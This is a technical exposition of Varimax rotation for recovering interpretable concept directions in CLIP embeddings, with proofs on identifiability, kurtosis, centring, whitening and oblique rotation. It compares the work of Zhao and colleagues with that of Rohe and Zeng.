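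Rohe and Zeng avoid this problem by summing absolute values. Zhao and colleagues obtained results, so either the adjusted sums were positive in their data or their code differs from the printed formula. An implementation should use absolute values.

It is less clear that embeddings need this scaling. If an embedding has length one and 512 coordinates, the absolute values of its coordinates sum to at most 22.6, and to about 18 if the coordinates resemble Gaussian draws. The row sums therefore vary much less than those of the citation matrix. Rotating the whole embedding space would also change these sums, even though it would not change how CLIP matches images to captions.

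The analyst also has to undo the scaling. ZY' approximates Ã, so recovering the original embeddings requires multiplying it by D_r^{1/2} on the left and D_c^{1/2} on the right. In the original coordinates, the concept directions are the columns of D_c^{1/2}Y, which are generally no longer at right angles. The analyst also needs to apply the same column scaling to the text embeddings before multiplying them by Y, but the printed labelling algorithm uses the unscaled T.

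### Centring and the first singular vector

Without centring, the first singular vector mostly describes the average embedding. Zhao and colleagues observed that its loadings cluster around a constant, so they give little information about how the images differ. They drop this vector when testing for structure and plotting the streaks. Their decomposition algorithm, as printed, neither centres the data nor drops the vector.

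This can distort the rotation. For example, suppose 20 images all have a loading of 3 on the first axis, which represents the mean. On the second axis, one image scores 1, another scores −1 and the other 18 score 0. The second axis is already sparse, but the Varimax score of UD is only 0.09. Turning the axes by 45 degrees raises the score to 1.85, even though every image then has loadings between 1.4 and 2.8 in size on both axes. The score rises because adding a large constant to a loading makes its square vary more. The square (3 + y)² contains the term 6y, which is much larger than y² when y is small.

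Varimax on U is less vulnerable because every column of U has the same sum of squares. In the same example, the turn lowers the sum of fourth powers from 0.55 to 0.43, so Varimax keeps the sparse axis.

Adding a constant to every image's loading on an axis doesn't change the order of the images, so the top nine may still share a clear theme even when the axis contains part of the mean embedding. Deleting the axis is more sensitive to this problem, because it also removes that part of the mean from every image.

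Subtracting the mean embedding before the SVD prevents the problem, and the proof that Varimax finds the true axes also relies on this centring. Centring is better than dropping the first singular vector, which discards any real differences between images along that direction. After centring, the first singular vector describes real variation, so the analyst should keep it.

Rohe and Zeng subtract the row means as well as the column means, which centres both factors in their model. For embeddings, subtracting the row means removes the direction in which all 512 coordinates are equal, and there is no reason to single out that direction. Rohe and Zeng advise against centring when every input belongs to exactly one group, but photographs usually combine several concepts.

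After centring, a loading of zero means the average loading for a concept, not its absence. If 5% of the images show snow and have an original loading of 1, while the rest have 0, the centred loadings are 0.95 and −0.05. Setting them all to zero and adding back the mean gives every image a snow loading of 0.05, close to having no snow. If half the images show snow, the same operation gives every image a loading of 0.5, so the edited embeddings no longer differ along the snow direction but are all halfway between snow and no snow.

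## Under what assumptions is the rotation unique up to order and sign?

The rotation is unique up to order and sign if the loadings are independent and leptokurtic. Rohe and Zeng proved this for loadings with equal variances, and Zhao and colleagues extended the result to unequal variances.

### The rotation that Varimax has to undo

Suppose that A = ZY' holds exactly, with the true loadings in Z and orthonormal concept directions in Y. Subtracting the column means from A has the same effect as subtracting them from Z, because Y is the same for every input. Let Z̃ be the centred loadings. The SVD then gives Z̃Y' = UDV', and multiplying both sides by V on the right gives

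$$UD = \tilde Z\,Y'V.$$

The columns of Y and the columns of V are orthonormal bases of the same k-dimensional space, so Y'V is an orthogonal matrix. The SVD therefore returns the true centred loadings turned by an unknown rotation. Varimax has to find the matrix R₀ = V'Y, which undoes this rotation, since UDR₀ = Z̃ and VR₀ = Y.

An analyst who rotates U instead of UD faces a similar problem. In this case, Rohe and Zeng show that

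$$U = \tilde Z(\tilde Z'\tilde Z)^{-1/2}R_0'$$

for some orthogonal matrix R₀. The factor in the middle whitens the loadings. If the true loadings are uncorrelated and have variance one, this factor approaches a multiple of the identity matrix as the number of inputs grows, so U again contains the true loadings up to a rotation and a constant. Rohe and Zeng point out that U keeps no information about the means, variances or correlations of the true loadings, but keeps everything else about their distribution. Any evidence about R₀ must therefore come from features such as kurtosis.

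### The two theorems

Rohe and Zeng make four assumptions about the true loadings:

1. The rows of Z are independent draws from the same distribution.
2. Within each row, the k loadings are independent of one another. They may have different distributions.
3. Every loading has variance one.
4. Every loading is leptokurtic.

Under these assumptions, they prove that

$$\arg\max_{R}\; E[v(R)] = \{R_0P : P \text{ is a signed permutation}\},$$

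where v(R) is the Varimax score after applying R to the centred, unrotated loadings. The expected score is highest at the true rotation, and the only ties come from reordering the axes and flipping their signs.

This also proves that the axes are identifiable. The distribution of the data determines the expected score of every rotation, and therefore which rotations score highest. If two sets of axes satisfied the assumptions for the same distribution, both would have the highest expected score, so they could differ only in order and sign.

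Zhao and colleagues prove the same statement without the third assumption. Rohe and Zeng can assume unit variances without loss of generality because their model, ZBY', has a middle matrix B that absorbs any change of scale. The CLIP model, ZY', has no such matrix, so moving the scale of a loading into Y would change the length of a concept direction, which is fixed at one. Zhao and colleagues also want the loadings to show that some concepts vary more than others.

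### The proof

Take one input and let z_1, …, z_k be its centred loadings, with variances s_j² and excess kurtoses e_j > 0. Let O = R₀'R be the rotation that is left over after the analyst applies R. The rotated loading on axis l is

$$w_l = \sum_j O_{jl}z_j.$$

Because O is orthogonal, the squared entries in each row and each column sum to one. We want to show that the expected score is highest exactly when O is a signed permutation.

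**The expected score.** On each axis, Varimax computes the variance of n squared loadings, dividing by n. For independent draws from one distribution, the expected value of this quantity is (1 − 1/n) times the true variance of w_l². The factor is the same for every rotation, so it is enough to maximise

$$V(O) = \sum_l\left[E(w_l^4) - \big(E(w_l^2)\big)^2\right].$$

**The moments.** Expanding w_l⁴ produces products of four loadings. If some loading appears in a product an odd number of times, the product has mean zero, because the loadings are independent and have mean zero. Only fourth powers and products of two squares remain:

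$$E(w_l^4) = \sum_j (e_j+3)s_j^4O_{jl}^4 + 3\sum_{h\ne j}s_h^2s_j^2O_{hl}^2O_{jl}^2.$$

The 3 in the first sum supplies the terms that the second sum needs to become a perfect square, so

$$E(w_l^4) = \sum_j e_js_j^4O_{jl}^4 + 3\Big(\sum_j s_j^2O_{jl}^2\Big)^2.$$

The expected square of w_l is Σ_j s_j²O_jl². Subtracting the square of this sum leaves two copies of it, and adding over the axes gives

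$$V(O) = \sum_j e_js_j^4\sum_l O_{jl}^4 + 2\sum_l\Big(\sum_j s_j^2O_{jl}^2\Big)^2.$$

The first term is at most Σ_j e_js_j⁴. Every O_jl² is between 0 and 1, so O_jl⁴ is at most O_jl², and the sum of O_jl⁴ along a row is at most 1. The bound follows because every e_j is positive. A row's sum equals 1 only if the row has a single non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1.

**The second term.** For a given axis l, the numbers O_jl² are weights that sum to one. Jensen's inequality, applied to squares, states that the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares:

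$$\Big(\sum_j O_{jl}^2s_j^2\Big)^2 \le \sum_j O_{jl}^2s_j^4.$$

Each row's weights also sum to one, so adding over l gives Σ_j s_j⁴. The second term is therefore at most 2Σ_j s_j⁴.

**The maximum.** Together the bounds give

$$V(O) \le \sum_j (e_j+2)s_j^4.$$

Every signed permutation reaches this value. Any other rotation has a row with at least two non-zero entries, so the first term is strictly below its bound. The maximisers are therefore exactly the signed permutations.

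Zhao and colleagues derive the same formula for the expected score, but their bounds on its two terms are k times too large because they keep an extra sum over the axes. A signed permutation doesn't reach these bounds when k is greater than 1, so the last step of their proof doesn't follow. The theorem is still correct, as the bounds above show.

Rohe and Zeng's proof covers the case where every variance is one. The second term is then 2k for every rotation, so only the first term affects which rotation is best. They expand the set of possible matrices of squared entries of O to all non-negative matrices whose rows and columns sum to one, and show that the maximum over this larger set is no higher.

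Both theorems concern the expected score. Rohe and Zeng say it is an open problem whether the best rotation is unique for an arbitrary table of numbers with more than two axes.

### What each assumption contributes

Under the first assumption, every input has the same moments, so one formula describes the whole data set. The assumption also keeps the score of a large sample close to its expected value.

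Independence within a row removes the odd products and makes the mean of z_h²z_j² equal to s_h²s_j². The proof uses independence for nothing else, so it also works for any loadings whose products of up to four factors have the same means as under independence. For example, loadings with random, independent signs and uncorrelated squares qualify, even if their sizes depend on one another in other ways. Rohe and Zeng likewise describe independence as sufficient but not necessary. Concepts that occur together or exclude one another usually violate even the weaker condition.

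Leptokurtosis makes the coefficients e_js_j⁴ positive. The sum of O_jl⁴ along a row measures how concentrated the row is, so positive coefficients reward rotations that keep each true loading on one axis. A negative coefficient would reward spreading that loading over several axes.

When Varimax rotates UD, the variances act as weights, so a loading with twice the standard deviation of another counts 16 times as much at the same kurtosis. When it rotates U, only kurtosis matters, because whitening has made the variances equal. The two versions have the same maximisers under the assumptions, but they favour different concepts when the assumptions hold only approximately.

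The formula also shows that, under the theorem's assumptions, the term Varimax subtracts never moves the maximum. On UD, subtracting this term favours columns with equal sums of squares, which could move the axes away from the concepts. But the expected fourth powers contain three copies of the term, and Varimax subtracts only one. The remaining two copies favour the true axes if the variances differ, and are constant across rotations if the variances are equal.

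### Two axes

With two axes and unit variances, the leftover rotation is a turn by some angle θ. Each row of O has squared entries cos²θ and sin²θ, and

$$\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta = 1-\tfrac12\sin^2 2\theta.$$

The second term of V equals 4 at every angle, so

$$V(\theta) = 4 + (e_1+e_2)\left(1-\tfrac12\sin^2 2\theta\right).$$

If e_1 + e_2 is positive, the score is highest at 0 degrees and at every further quarter turn, all of which give the same axes, and lowest halfway between these angles. If the sum is zero, the score is the same at every angle. If the sum is negative, the highest and lowest points swap, so Varimax turns the axes by 45 degrees.

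For example, suppose 5% of images show snow and 10% show butterflies, independently. The excess kurtoses of the two loadings are about 15.1 and 5.1. The expected score is 24.2 at the true axes, 23.0 after rotating 10 degrees away from them, and 14.1 after rotating 45 degrees away.

Only the sum of the two excess kurtoses matters, so one loading can have zero or even slightly negative excess kurtosis as long as the sum is positive. Once Varimax has found the snow axis, the other axis must be at right angles to it, whatever the distribution of the second loading.

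By the same reasoning, Varimax identifies the axes for any number of whitened loadings if and only if every pair of excess kurtoses has a positive sum. The condition is necessary because turning two axes by 45 degrees would leave the score unchanged if their excess kurtoses summed to zero, and would raise it if the sum were negative.

It is also sufficient. A positive sum for every pair means that at most one kurtosis, say e_1, is zero or negative. Spreading the first loading over several axes can then raise the score, but it also forces other loadings to spread. In each column l, every other squared entry is at most 1 − O_1l², and these entries add up to 1 − O_1l². Hence

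$$\sum_{j\ne1}O_{jl}^2(1-O_{jl}^2)\;\ge\;O_{1l}^2(1-O_{1l}^2).$$

When we sum both sides over the columns, the left side measures how much the other loadings spread, and the right side measures how much the first one spreads. Every other kurtosis is larger than the absolute value of e_1, so the loss outweighs the gain unless O is a signed permutation.

### Sparse loadings are leptokurtic

An analyst can't observe the true loadings to check the kurtosis assumption, but sparsity is a reason to expect it to hold. Rohe and Zeng show that a concept satisfies the assumption if it is absent from more than five sixths of the images, however its strength varies in the rest.

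For an on/off concept, whose loading is 1 in a fraction p of the inputs and 0 in the rest, the excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-6.$$

This is positive when p(1 − p) is less than 1/6, that is, when p is below ½ − 1/√12 ≈ 0.211 or above ½ + 1/√12 ≈ 0.789.

| Share of inputs with the concept | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 |
| 1% | 95 |
| 5% | 15.1 |
| 10% | 5.1 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 30% | −1.2 |
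| 50% | −2 |

The formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so a concept present in 95% of images is as leptokurtic as one present in 5%. Kurtosis is high when either the presence or the absence of a concept is rare.

The five-sixths threshold corresponds to a concept present in 16.7% of images, which is stricter than the 21.1% threshold for on/off concepts. Rohe and Zeng note this difference but don't resolve it. A short argument shows that the 21.1% threshold is enough for every variable.

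Let X be zero with probability q > ½ and non-zero with probability p = 1 − q > 0. Let θ be its mean, σ² its variance and t = θ²/σ². Whenever X is zero, it differs from its mean by θ. These cases contribute qθ² to the variance and qθ⁴ to the fourth central moment. The other cases must supply the rest of the variance, (1 − qt)σ², and they have total probability p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they contribute at least (1 − qt)²σ⁴/p to the fourth moment. Hence

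$$\frac{E[(X-\theta)^4]}{\sigma^4} \ge qt^2+\frac{(1-qt)^2}{p}.$$

The same inequality, applied to the mean, shows that t is at most p/q. The right-hand side falls as t rises from 0 to p/q, so its lowest value is the one at p/q, which is 1/(pq) − 3. Subtracting another 3 gives

$$\text{excess kurtosis} \ge \frac{1}{pq}-6,$$

which is exactly the value for an on/off concept. Among all variables that are zero with a given probability above one half, the on/off variable therefore has the lowest kurtosis. Any variation in strength can only help. If snow is absent from 90% of images and present to varying degrees in the others, its excess kurtosis is at least 5.1.

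Loadings in real embeddings are rarely exactly zero, so in their preprint Rohe and Zeng consider a sparse variable plus independent noise. If the noise has less than ε times the variance of the sparse variable, and the sparse variable's excess kurtosis is at least 3(1 + ε)² − 3, the sum is leptokurtic whatever the distribution of the noise. For snow in 5% of images, this allows noise with up to about 1.45 times the variance of the snow loading. Gaussian noise shrinks the excess kurtosis but can't change its sign. If the noise has the same variance as the snow loading, the excess kurtosis falls from 15.1 to 3.8.

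A loading can also be leptokurtic without being sparse. An exponential variable, for example, is never exactly zero, but it has a long tail and an excess kurtosis of 6. In their preprint, Rohe and Zeng apply Varimax to document topics using the gamma family, which includes the exponential and whose members are all leptokurtic.

### Why the data must be centred

The proof requires loadings with mean zero so that the odd products disappear. Zhao and colleagues state the theorem with the uncentred matrix Z, but their proof uses the centred matrix Z̃. Their printed algorithm doesn't subtract the mean, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

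Without centring, Varimax can be slightly wrong even with unlimited data. For example, when two independent on/off concepts are present in 5% and 20% of images, the expected Varimax score for rotations of the uncentred UD peaks about half a degree from the true axes.

If Varimax rotates U, omitting the centring causes a different problem. The two concepts are independent, but both loadings are non-negative and their product is positive in 1% of images. The uncentred columns therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees. Whitening makes the columns orthogonal, but the radial streaks are then no longer perpendicular, so no rotation can align both axes with their streaks. After centring, independent loadings are uncorrelated, so in a large sample whitening only changes their scale.

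These errors are small for two rare concepts, but the means of many concepts add up. With 50 independent concepts, each present in 5% of images, the mean square of the uncentred data is about 3.6 times as large in the direction of the average embedding as in the other directions of the concept space. In Rohe and Zeng's experience, centring has a small but noticeable effect on whether the streaks are at right angles.

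The exception is data in which every input belongs to exactly one group. Each row of Z then has at most one non-zero loading, so the columns are already orthogonal, and subtracting their means makes them negatively correlated. The loadings are also dependent, so neither theorem applies.

The analyst can still recover the original loadings after centring. Once Varimax has found the directions in Y, multiplying the uncentred embeddings by Y gives Z with its means included, up to the order and sign of the columns.

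### Maxwell's theorem and independent component analysis

Maxwell's theorem, that independent variables are Gaussian if no rotation changes their joint distribution, has a short proof for two variables with continuous, positive densities f and g. If no rotation changes their joint density, it depends only on the distance from the origin, so

$$\log f(x)+\log g(y) = h(x^2+y^2)$$

for some function h. Setting y = 0, then x = 0, then both, and combining the results gives

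$$h(x^2)+h(y^2) = h(x^2+y^2)+h(0).$$

A continuous function with this property is a straight line. The joint density is therefore proportional to exp(−c(x² + y²)) for some constant c, which is the density of two independent Gaussians with equal variances.

Maxwell's theorem does not establish how much of the rotation the data determine. Suppose two of three independent loadings are Gaussian with equal variances and the third is sparse. Some rotations change the joint distribution, as the theorem implies. But rotating the two Gaussian axes within their plane leaves the distribution unchanged, so only the third axis is identifiable. For this reason, Rohe and Zeng say only that Maxwell's theorem makes the axes "partially identifiable".

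A stronger theorem comes from independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. Like Varimax on U, many ICA methods first whiten the data and then find a rotation.

Peter Bickel and colleagues cite Pierre Comon's 1994 identifiability theorem in the printed discussion of Rohe and Zeng's paper. For whitened data, the theorem applies when the components of z are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. If O is orthogonal and the components of zO are also independent, then O is a signed permutation.

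The theorem follows from an older result by Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose O is not a signed permutation. Then at least two of its rows have more than one non-zero entry, because if all but one row lay along coordinate axes, the last would too. The two corresponding variables each contribute to more than one component of zO, so both must be Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption.

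Comon's theorem makes weaker assumptions than the Varimax theorems because it places no condition on kurtosis. The axes can therefore be identifiable even when Varimax fails to find them. Kaizheng Wang gives an example in the same discussion, where one loading is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the other is Gaussian. Since only one loading is Gaussian, the data determine the axes. But the excess kurtoses are −2 and 0, so Varimax returns axes rotated 45 degrees from the true ones.

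Bickel and colleagues ask whether Rohe and Zeng's leptokurtosis assumption is necessary. Comon's theorem shows that identifiability doesn't require it, and Varimax on whitened loadings needs only the weaker condition on pairs of kurtoses.

Changing the criterion can remove most of the remaining restriction. The ICA method FastICA, as Bickel and colleagues describe it, maximises the sum of the squared excess kurtoses. Squaring makes strongly negative values count as much as strongly positive ones, so without noise the method works whenever every loading has non-zero excess kurtosis. In Wang's example, the sum of squares is 4 at the true axes and 0.5 at 45 degrees, so this criterion finds the true axes. It would also handle concepts present in half of all images, but it would still fail on several on/off concepts present in exactly 21.1% of images, because their excess kurtosis is zero even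 though they are far from Gaussian. Bickel and colleagues cite a 2005 method by Aiyou Chen and Bickel that doesn't depend on kurtosis and so avoids this exception.

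## Must the concept directions be orthogonal, and when would PCA alone have found them?

Concept directions don't have to be orthogonal. Varimax always applies an orthogonal rotation, but applying it to U instead of UD can give directions at any angle to each other. If the true directions are orthogonal and the loadings are uncorrelated, PCA usually finds them without any rotation.

### Two models of the same embeddings

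Zhao and colleagues assume that A = ZY' with orthonormal directions in Y, and they rotate UD. Their estimated directions, the columns of VR, are always orthonormal. Rohe and Zeng instead assume that A equals ZBY' on average, where B is a general k × k matrix, and they rotate U. The SVD then splits differently:

$$A \approx UDV' = (UR)(R'DV').$$

The loadings are now UR, and the concept directions are the rows of W = R'DV'. The inner products between these directions are the entries of

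$$WW' = R'D^2R.$$

This matrix is diagonal only if R never mixes axes with different singular values. Otherwise some of the directions are oblique, meaning they don't meet at right angles. For example, if the singular values are 2 and 1, a 45-degree rotation gives two directions whose cosine similarity has an absolute value of 0.6, so their lines meet at 53 degrees.

When the analyst rotates UD, the same matrix R'D²R contains the inner products between the columns of loadings. In the example, the directions stay orthogonal, but the correlation between the loadings on the two axes is 0.6 in absolute value if the data are centred. If the singular values are distinct, only the SVD axes have both orthogonal directions and uncorrelated loadings. Any other rotation loses the orthogonal directions if applied to U, or the uncorrelated loadings if applied to UD. Hayashi, Tomita and Tanaka (2008),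 in *Rotation of Axes for Principal Component Analysis*, likewise point out that one must decide how to normalise the eigenvectors before rotating principal components.

Rohe and Zeng advise using U. If the true loadings are uncorrelated and have equal variances, U equals ZR₀' up to a constant, so multiplying by R₀ recovers Z. Scaling by D first gives

$$UDR_0 = Z(R_0'DR_0),$$

and the matrix in brackets generally mixes the loadings again. They warn that this scaling, which is common in factor-analysis software, can make independent factors look as if they were not orthogonal. The CLIP method scales by D all the same. This does no harm under the CLIP model, where orthonormal directions and uncorrelated loadings make R₀'DR₀ diagonal.

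UD also has advantages over whitening. If the directions really are orthogonal but two loadings have a correlation of 0.3, UD keeps the streaks at right angles, whereas whitening moves them to about 107 degrees apart (a cosine of −0.3). Even the best perpendicular axes are then about 9 degrees off. Whitening also gives the weakest of the k retained axes as much weight as the strongest, and the weakest may contain the most noise.

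Rohe and Zeng accept that whitening can skew the streaks of correlated factors, but find that the streaks often stay close to right angles. They quote Kaiser, who said that rotating unit-length eigenvectors gets an analyst "99% of the way" to recovering correlated factors. He based the figure on 40 or 50 studies in which the factors from this rotation had an average correlation of 0.99 with those from his more elaborate version of the same solution. The elaboration therefore made little difference, but the correlation doesn't measure how close either version was to the true factors.

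### What the matrix B does

The matrix B absorbs the scale of the loadings and also determines the angles between the concept directions. In ZBY', the direction of concept j is row j of BY'. When Y has orthonormal columns, the inner products between these rows are the entries of BB', so the directions still need only be linearly independent, not orthogonal. Rohe and Zeng note that their model becomes the usual ICA model if BY' is treated as a single mixing matrix.

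They keep B and Y separate because the columns of their citation matrix are journals, which form groups of their own. B describes how the groups of citing journals relate to the groups of cited ones. When they estimated B after setting negative loadings to zero, it was close to diagonal, as expected if journals mostly cite their own field. The columns of an embedding matrix are 512 unnamed coordinates, so an analyst has little reason to look for groups among them and can skip the second rotation and use W directly.

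B can also be read as a record of correlations between factors, which reveals an ambiguity in the question of orthogonality. Suppose the loadings in S are independent with equal variances, and the directions in W are oblique. We can always write W = CY', where C = (WW')^{1/2} and Y has orthonormal columns. Then

$$SW = (SC)Y'.$$

The left side describes independent concepts with oblique directions, and the right side describes correlated concepts with orthogonal directions. Both give the same embeddings. We can learn from the data which axes make the loadings independent, but whether a concept's loadings ought to be independent depends on what the concept means.

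### When PCA has already found the directions

Return to the model with orthonormal Y, and suppose that the loadings are uncorrelated with variances s₁², …, s_k². The covariance matrix of the embeddings is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a) = Y\,\mathrm{diag}(s_1^2,\dots,s_k^2)\,Y'.$$

Multiplying this matrix by y_j gives s_j²y_j, so every concept direction is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the variance of that concept's loading. If the variances are distinct and non-zero, these eigenvectors are unique up to sign. PCA computes these eigenvectors, so given unlimited data it recovers Y, with the concepts in order of variance.

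Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, state this result as a theorem about concept discovery. The theorem doesn't require independent or leptokurtic loadings, and it holds even for Gaussian ones. The axes are identifiable here because the model assumes orthogonal directions. Anderson and Rubin saw orthogonality as a largely arbitrary convention, but in the CLIP model it is a claim about how the network represents concepts.

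If all the variances differ, the unknown rotation V'Y is already a signed permutation, so PCA alone finds the concept directions. The Varimax theorem for CLIP then guarantees only that Varimax will keep those directions. This limits what the theorem adds, although Zhao and colleagues describe allowing unequal variances as crucial.

Varimax is useful when two loadings have the same variance. Every pair of perpendicular directions in their plane is then a pair of eigenvectors, so PCA can't distinguish the concept directions from the other pairs. The formula for the expected score shows that they can be distinguished by kurtosis.

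Near ties cause a similar problem in a finite sample, because two independent loadings will have a small correlation by chance. This typically turns the PCA axes by about

$$\frac{s_1s_2}{\sqrt{n}\,|s_1^2-s_2^2|}$$

radians. With 50,000 images, the error is about 0.4 degrees if one variance is twice the other and 2.7 degrees if they differ by 10%. If they differ by much less than 1%, the sample may not show which is larger, and the axes can land almost anywhere in the plane.

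With many concepts, these errors accumulate. If 50 variances are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over a tenfold range, neighbouring variances differ by about 5%. To first order, a PCA axis in the middle of the range is about 10 degrees from its concept direction.

### What the CLIP comparison implies

If the CLIP model held exactly and the variances were well separated, the rotated axes would match the SVD axes. On CLIP they look clearly different. For example, there is a rotated axis for butterflies and an SVD axis for furniture and animals.

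The rotated and SVD axes are somewhat related. Zhao and colleagues list text labels for the SVD axes, and those for the furniture-and-animals axis include a monarch butterfly, a rain barrel, a room divider and the Gulf of Mexico. The description "Picture with two drumsticks" comes first on both the rotated axis for screws and the SVD axis beside it. The order of the axes is arbitrary after a rotation, so another SVD axis could match the butterfly direction better than the one displayed.

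If the difference is nevertheless real, chance correlations can explain it when many variances are nearly equal, but a 10-degree error would probably not turn a butterfly axis into one of furniture and animals. The preprocessing may also contribute, because omitting the centring can move the SVD axes away from the columns of Y, and so can scaling the columns of A.

Otherwise the directions are not orthogonal or the loadings are correlated, and even a small departure can make PCA miss the concepts. Suppose two independent concepts have variances of 1.05 and 1, and their directions are 87.5 degrees apart. Even with unlimited data, PCA returns axes about 30 degrees from the concepts, because the variances are so close that the small covariance created by the tilt rotates the axes this far. Varimax on UD would miss each direction by about 1.3 degrees if both loadings are strongly leptokurtic.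 This is the most favourable explanation of the CLIP result, because the model would be nearly right and Varimax would be correcting a weakness of PCA.

PCA can be right and Varimax wrong if the loadings are uncorrelated but dependent, or have negative excess kurtosis, so a difference between their axes doesn't by itself show that Varimax is more accurate. The readable images are evidence for Varimax, but the theorem can't explain its advantage, because under the theorem's assumptions PCA would do equally well unless some variances are equal.

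An analyst can check this by printing R. Under the CLIP model with centred data, any large entries outside the signed-permutation pattern should link axes with nearly equal singular values. Large entries that link axes with very different singular values are evidence against the model, because they make the rotated loadings in UDR correlated and the model assumes the loadings are independent.

Two directions drawn at random in 512 dimensions are typically within a few degrees of a right angle, so the directions for unrelated concepts could be almost orthogonal without any special mechanism. Orthogonality is less plausible for related concepts. The ImageNet dictionary of Zhao and colleagues includes one direction for a group of dogs and another for a single dog, and their method makes these orthogonal regardless of how the network represents the two concepts. Leemann and colleagues call orthogonality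 "arguably a strong condition" and point to ICA, which needs only linearly independent directions but requires the loadings to be statistically independent.

### Two concepts 60 degrees apart

Take two concepts with directions at 0 and 60 degrees. Their loadings z₁ and z₂ are independent with mean zero, variance one and the same excess kurtosis e. The embedding is

$$a = z_1(1,0) + z_2\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

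and its covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.433\\ 0.433 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, with eigenvectors at 30 and 120 degrees. The scores on these axes are (√3/2)(z₁ + z₂) and ½(z₂ − z₁). PCA therefore finds the sum and difference of the concepts, and each axis mixes them equally.

Whitening divides each score by its standard deviation, which gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. These are the true loadings rotated by 45 degrees, and varimax undoes this rotation whenever e is positive. The rows of W are then (1, 0) and (½, √3/2), up to order and sign, so the method recovers both oblique directions exactly.

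*Seconder of the vote of thanks to Rohe & Zeng* (Pensky, 2023) reports the same kind of recovery in finite-sample simulations. The simulations used two strongly leptokurtic factors and a matrix B with random entries between 0 and 1, so the two directions generally met at an acute angle. Without noise, the error in the loadings fell from 0.17 with 100 rows to 0.08 with 500, relative to loadings with a root mean square of 1.

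**Unwhitened scores.** If we turn the axes by β from the principal axes, the expected Varimax score is

$$V(\beta)=4+\tfrac74e+\left(1-\tfrac e2\right)\cos^2 2\beta.$$

When the excess kurtosis e is below 2, the score is highest at β = 0, so Varimax stays at the principal axes of 30 and 120 degrees. When e is above 2, the score is highest at β = 45 degrees, which moves the axes to −15 and 75 degrees. At exactly 2, every rotation has the same score. An on/off concept present in 14.6% of images has an excess kurtosis of 2. Rarer concepts have a higher excess kurtosis, so Varimax turns the axes by 45 degrees for them.

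The switch happens because kurtosis pulls the Varimax axes toward the streaks, while unequal variances pull them toward the principal axes. Unequal variances have this effect even in Gaussian data, where Varimax on UD returns the principal axes although there are no streaks. Unequal spread can also look like a preferred direction, so Zhao and colleagues test for structure using U rather than the raw embeddings.

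Even when e is above 2, each axis is 15 degrees from its concept. No perpendicular pair can do better, because the axes are 30 degrees further apart than the concepts. The first axis gives the score 0.97z₁ + 0.26z₂ and the second gives 0.26z₁ + 0.97z₂. These scores have a correlation of 0.5, although the concepts are independent. About 93% of the variance on each axis still comes from one concept, so its top images may look clear. Clear images are therefore weak evidence that the direction is correct.

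The same calculation works for other angles. If the angle γ between the directions is between 45 and 90 degrees, Varimax on UD rotates away from the principal axes only if e exceeds −4cos²γ/cos 2γ.

| Angle between the directions | Excess kurtosis must exceed | Error of each axis once it does |
|---|---|---|
| 80° | 0.13 | 5° |
| 70° | 0.61 | 10° |
| 60° | 2 | 15° |
| 50° | 9.5 | 20° |

If the two concept directions are 45 degrees apart or less, varimax on UD always returns the sum and the difference of the two concepts, however sparse they are and however high their kurtosis is.

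Oblique directions also change how an analyst measures and deletes a concept. An image that contains only the second concept has the embedding (½, √3/2). Its inner product with the first direction is 0.5, although its loading on the first concept is zero. Projecting out the first direction would therefore shorten the second concept's vector by 13% and turn it by 30 degrees. The correct loadings of a centred embedding a, written as a row, are aVD⁻¹R. To delete concept j, the analyst subtracts the embedding's loading on j times row j of W. With orthonormal directions, this reduces to the ordinary projection.

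### Oblique rotation

Psychologists have long used oblique rotations, which let the axes meet at angles other than 90 degrees. One of the best known is Promax, which Hendrickson and White published in 1964. It raises each Varimax loading to a power, keeping its sign, to produce a target in which the small loadings are almost zero. It then finds the linear transformation that brings the Varimax loadings closest to the target by least squares, and rescales the result. RDocumentation recommends powers of 2 to 4 and describes the transformation as a general linear one, whereas `varimax` applies a rotation.

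In the 60-degree example, suppose the concepts are so rare that almost no image shows both. After Varimax on UD, an image with only the first concept scores 27% as high on the second axis as on the first. Raising both scores to the fourth power reduces this ratio to 0.5%, and a linear transformation can match the reduced ratio for both concepts at once, so Promax nearly removes the 15-degree error.

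However, Promax depends on its starting point. If the two concept directions are 45 degrees apart or less, Varimax on UD leaves the axes at the sum and difference of the two directions. Both concepts then have their largest scores on the sum axis, and raising the scores to a power strengthens this mistake.

Oblique rotation also requires estimating more parameters. According to Peeters, fixing the axes in a factor model with correlated factors takes at least k² − k restrictions. When k is 50, that is 2,450 restrictions, twice the 1,225 angles of an orthogonal rotation.

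Varimax on U can find oblique directions while searching over only those 1,225 angles, because it assumes that the loadings are uncorrelated and have equal variances. A general set of 50 directions in 50 dimensions has 2,500 free parameters. Under this assumption, the covariance matrix determines 1,275 of them and the rotation determines the other 1,225. Chester Harris and Kaiser proposed rotating unit-length eigenvectors in 1964, and Kaiser later called the method "orthoblique". They thought it gave the ideal solution only if each row had a single non-zero loading. Rohe and Zeng show that rows can have several, provided the loadings are independent and leptokurtic.

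## How much data does the recovery need, and does the algorithm find the best rotation?

Both identification theorems describe the expected Varimax score, which an analyst could compute only with unlimited data. In a finite sample, the highest-scoring rotation differs from the true one because of sampling error, and a program may not find the highest-scoring rotation.

### Convergence as the data grow

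Rohe and Zeng also prove consistency, meaning that the estimated loadings converge to the true ones as the data matrix grows. The theorem keeps the four assumptions of their identification theorem and adds noise. Given the true factors, the entries of A are independent, with means given by ZBY'. The numbers of rows and columns, n and d, grow at the same rate while k stays fixed. The factors and the noise can't have very heavy tails, but counts and 0/1 entries are allowed.

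Under these conditions, the largest error in any row of loadings, after matching order and signs, is at most of order

$$\Delta^{-0.24}\,(\log n)^{2.75}.$$

Here Δ is n times the average expected entry of A. In a citation matrix, it is roughly the number of citations per journal. If the matrix doesn't become sparser as it grows, Δ grows in proportion to n.

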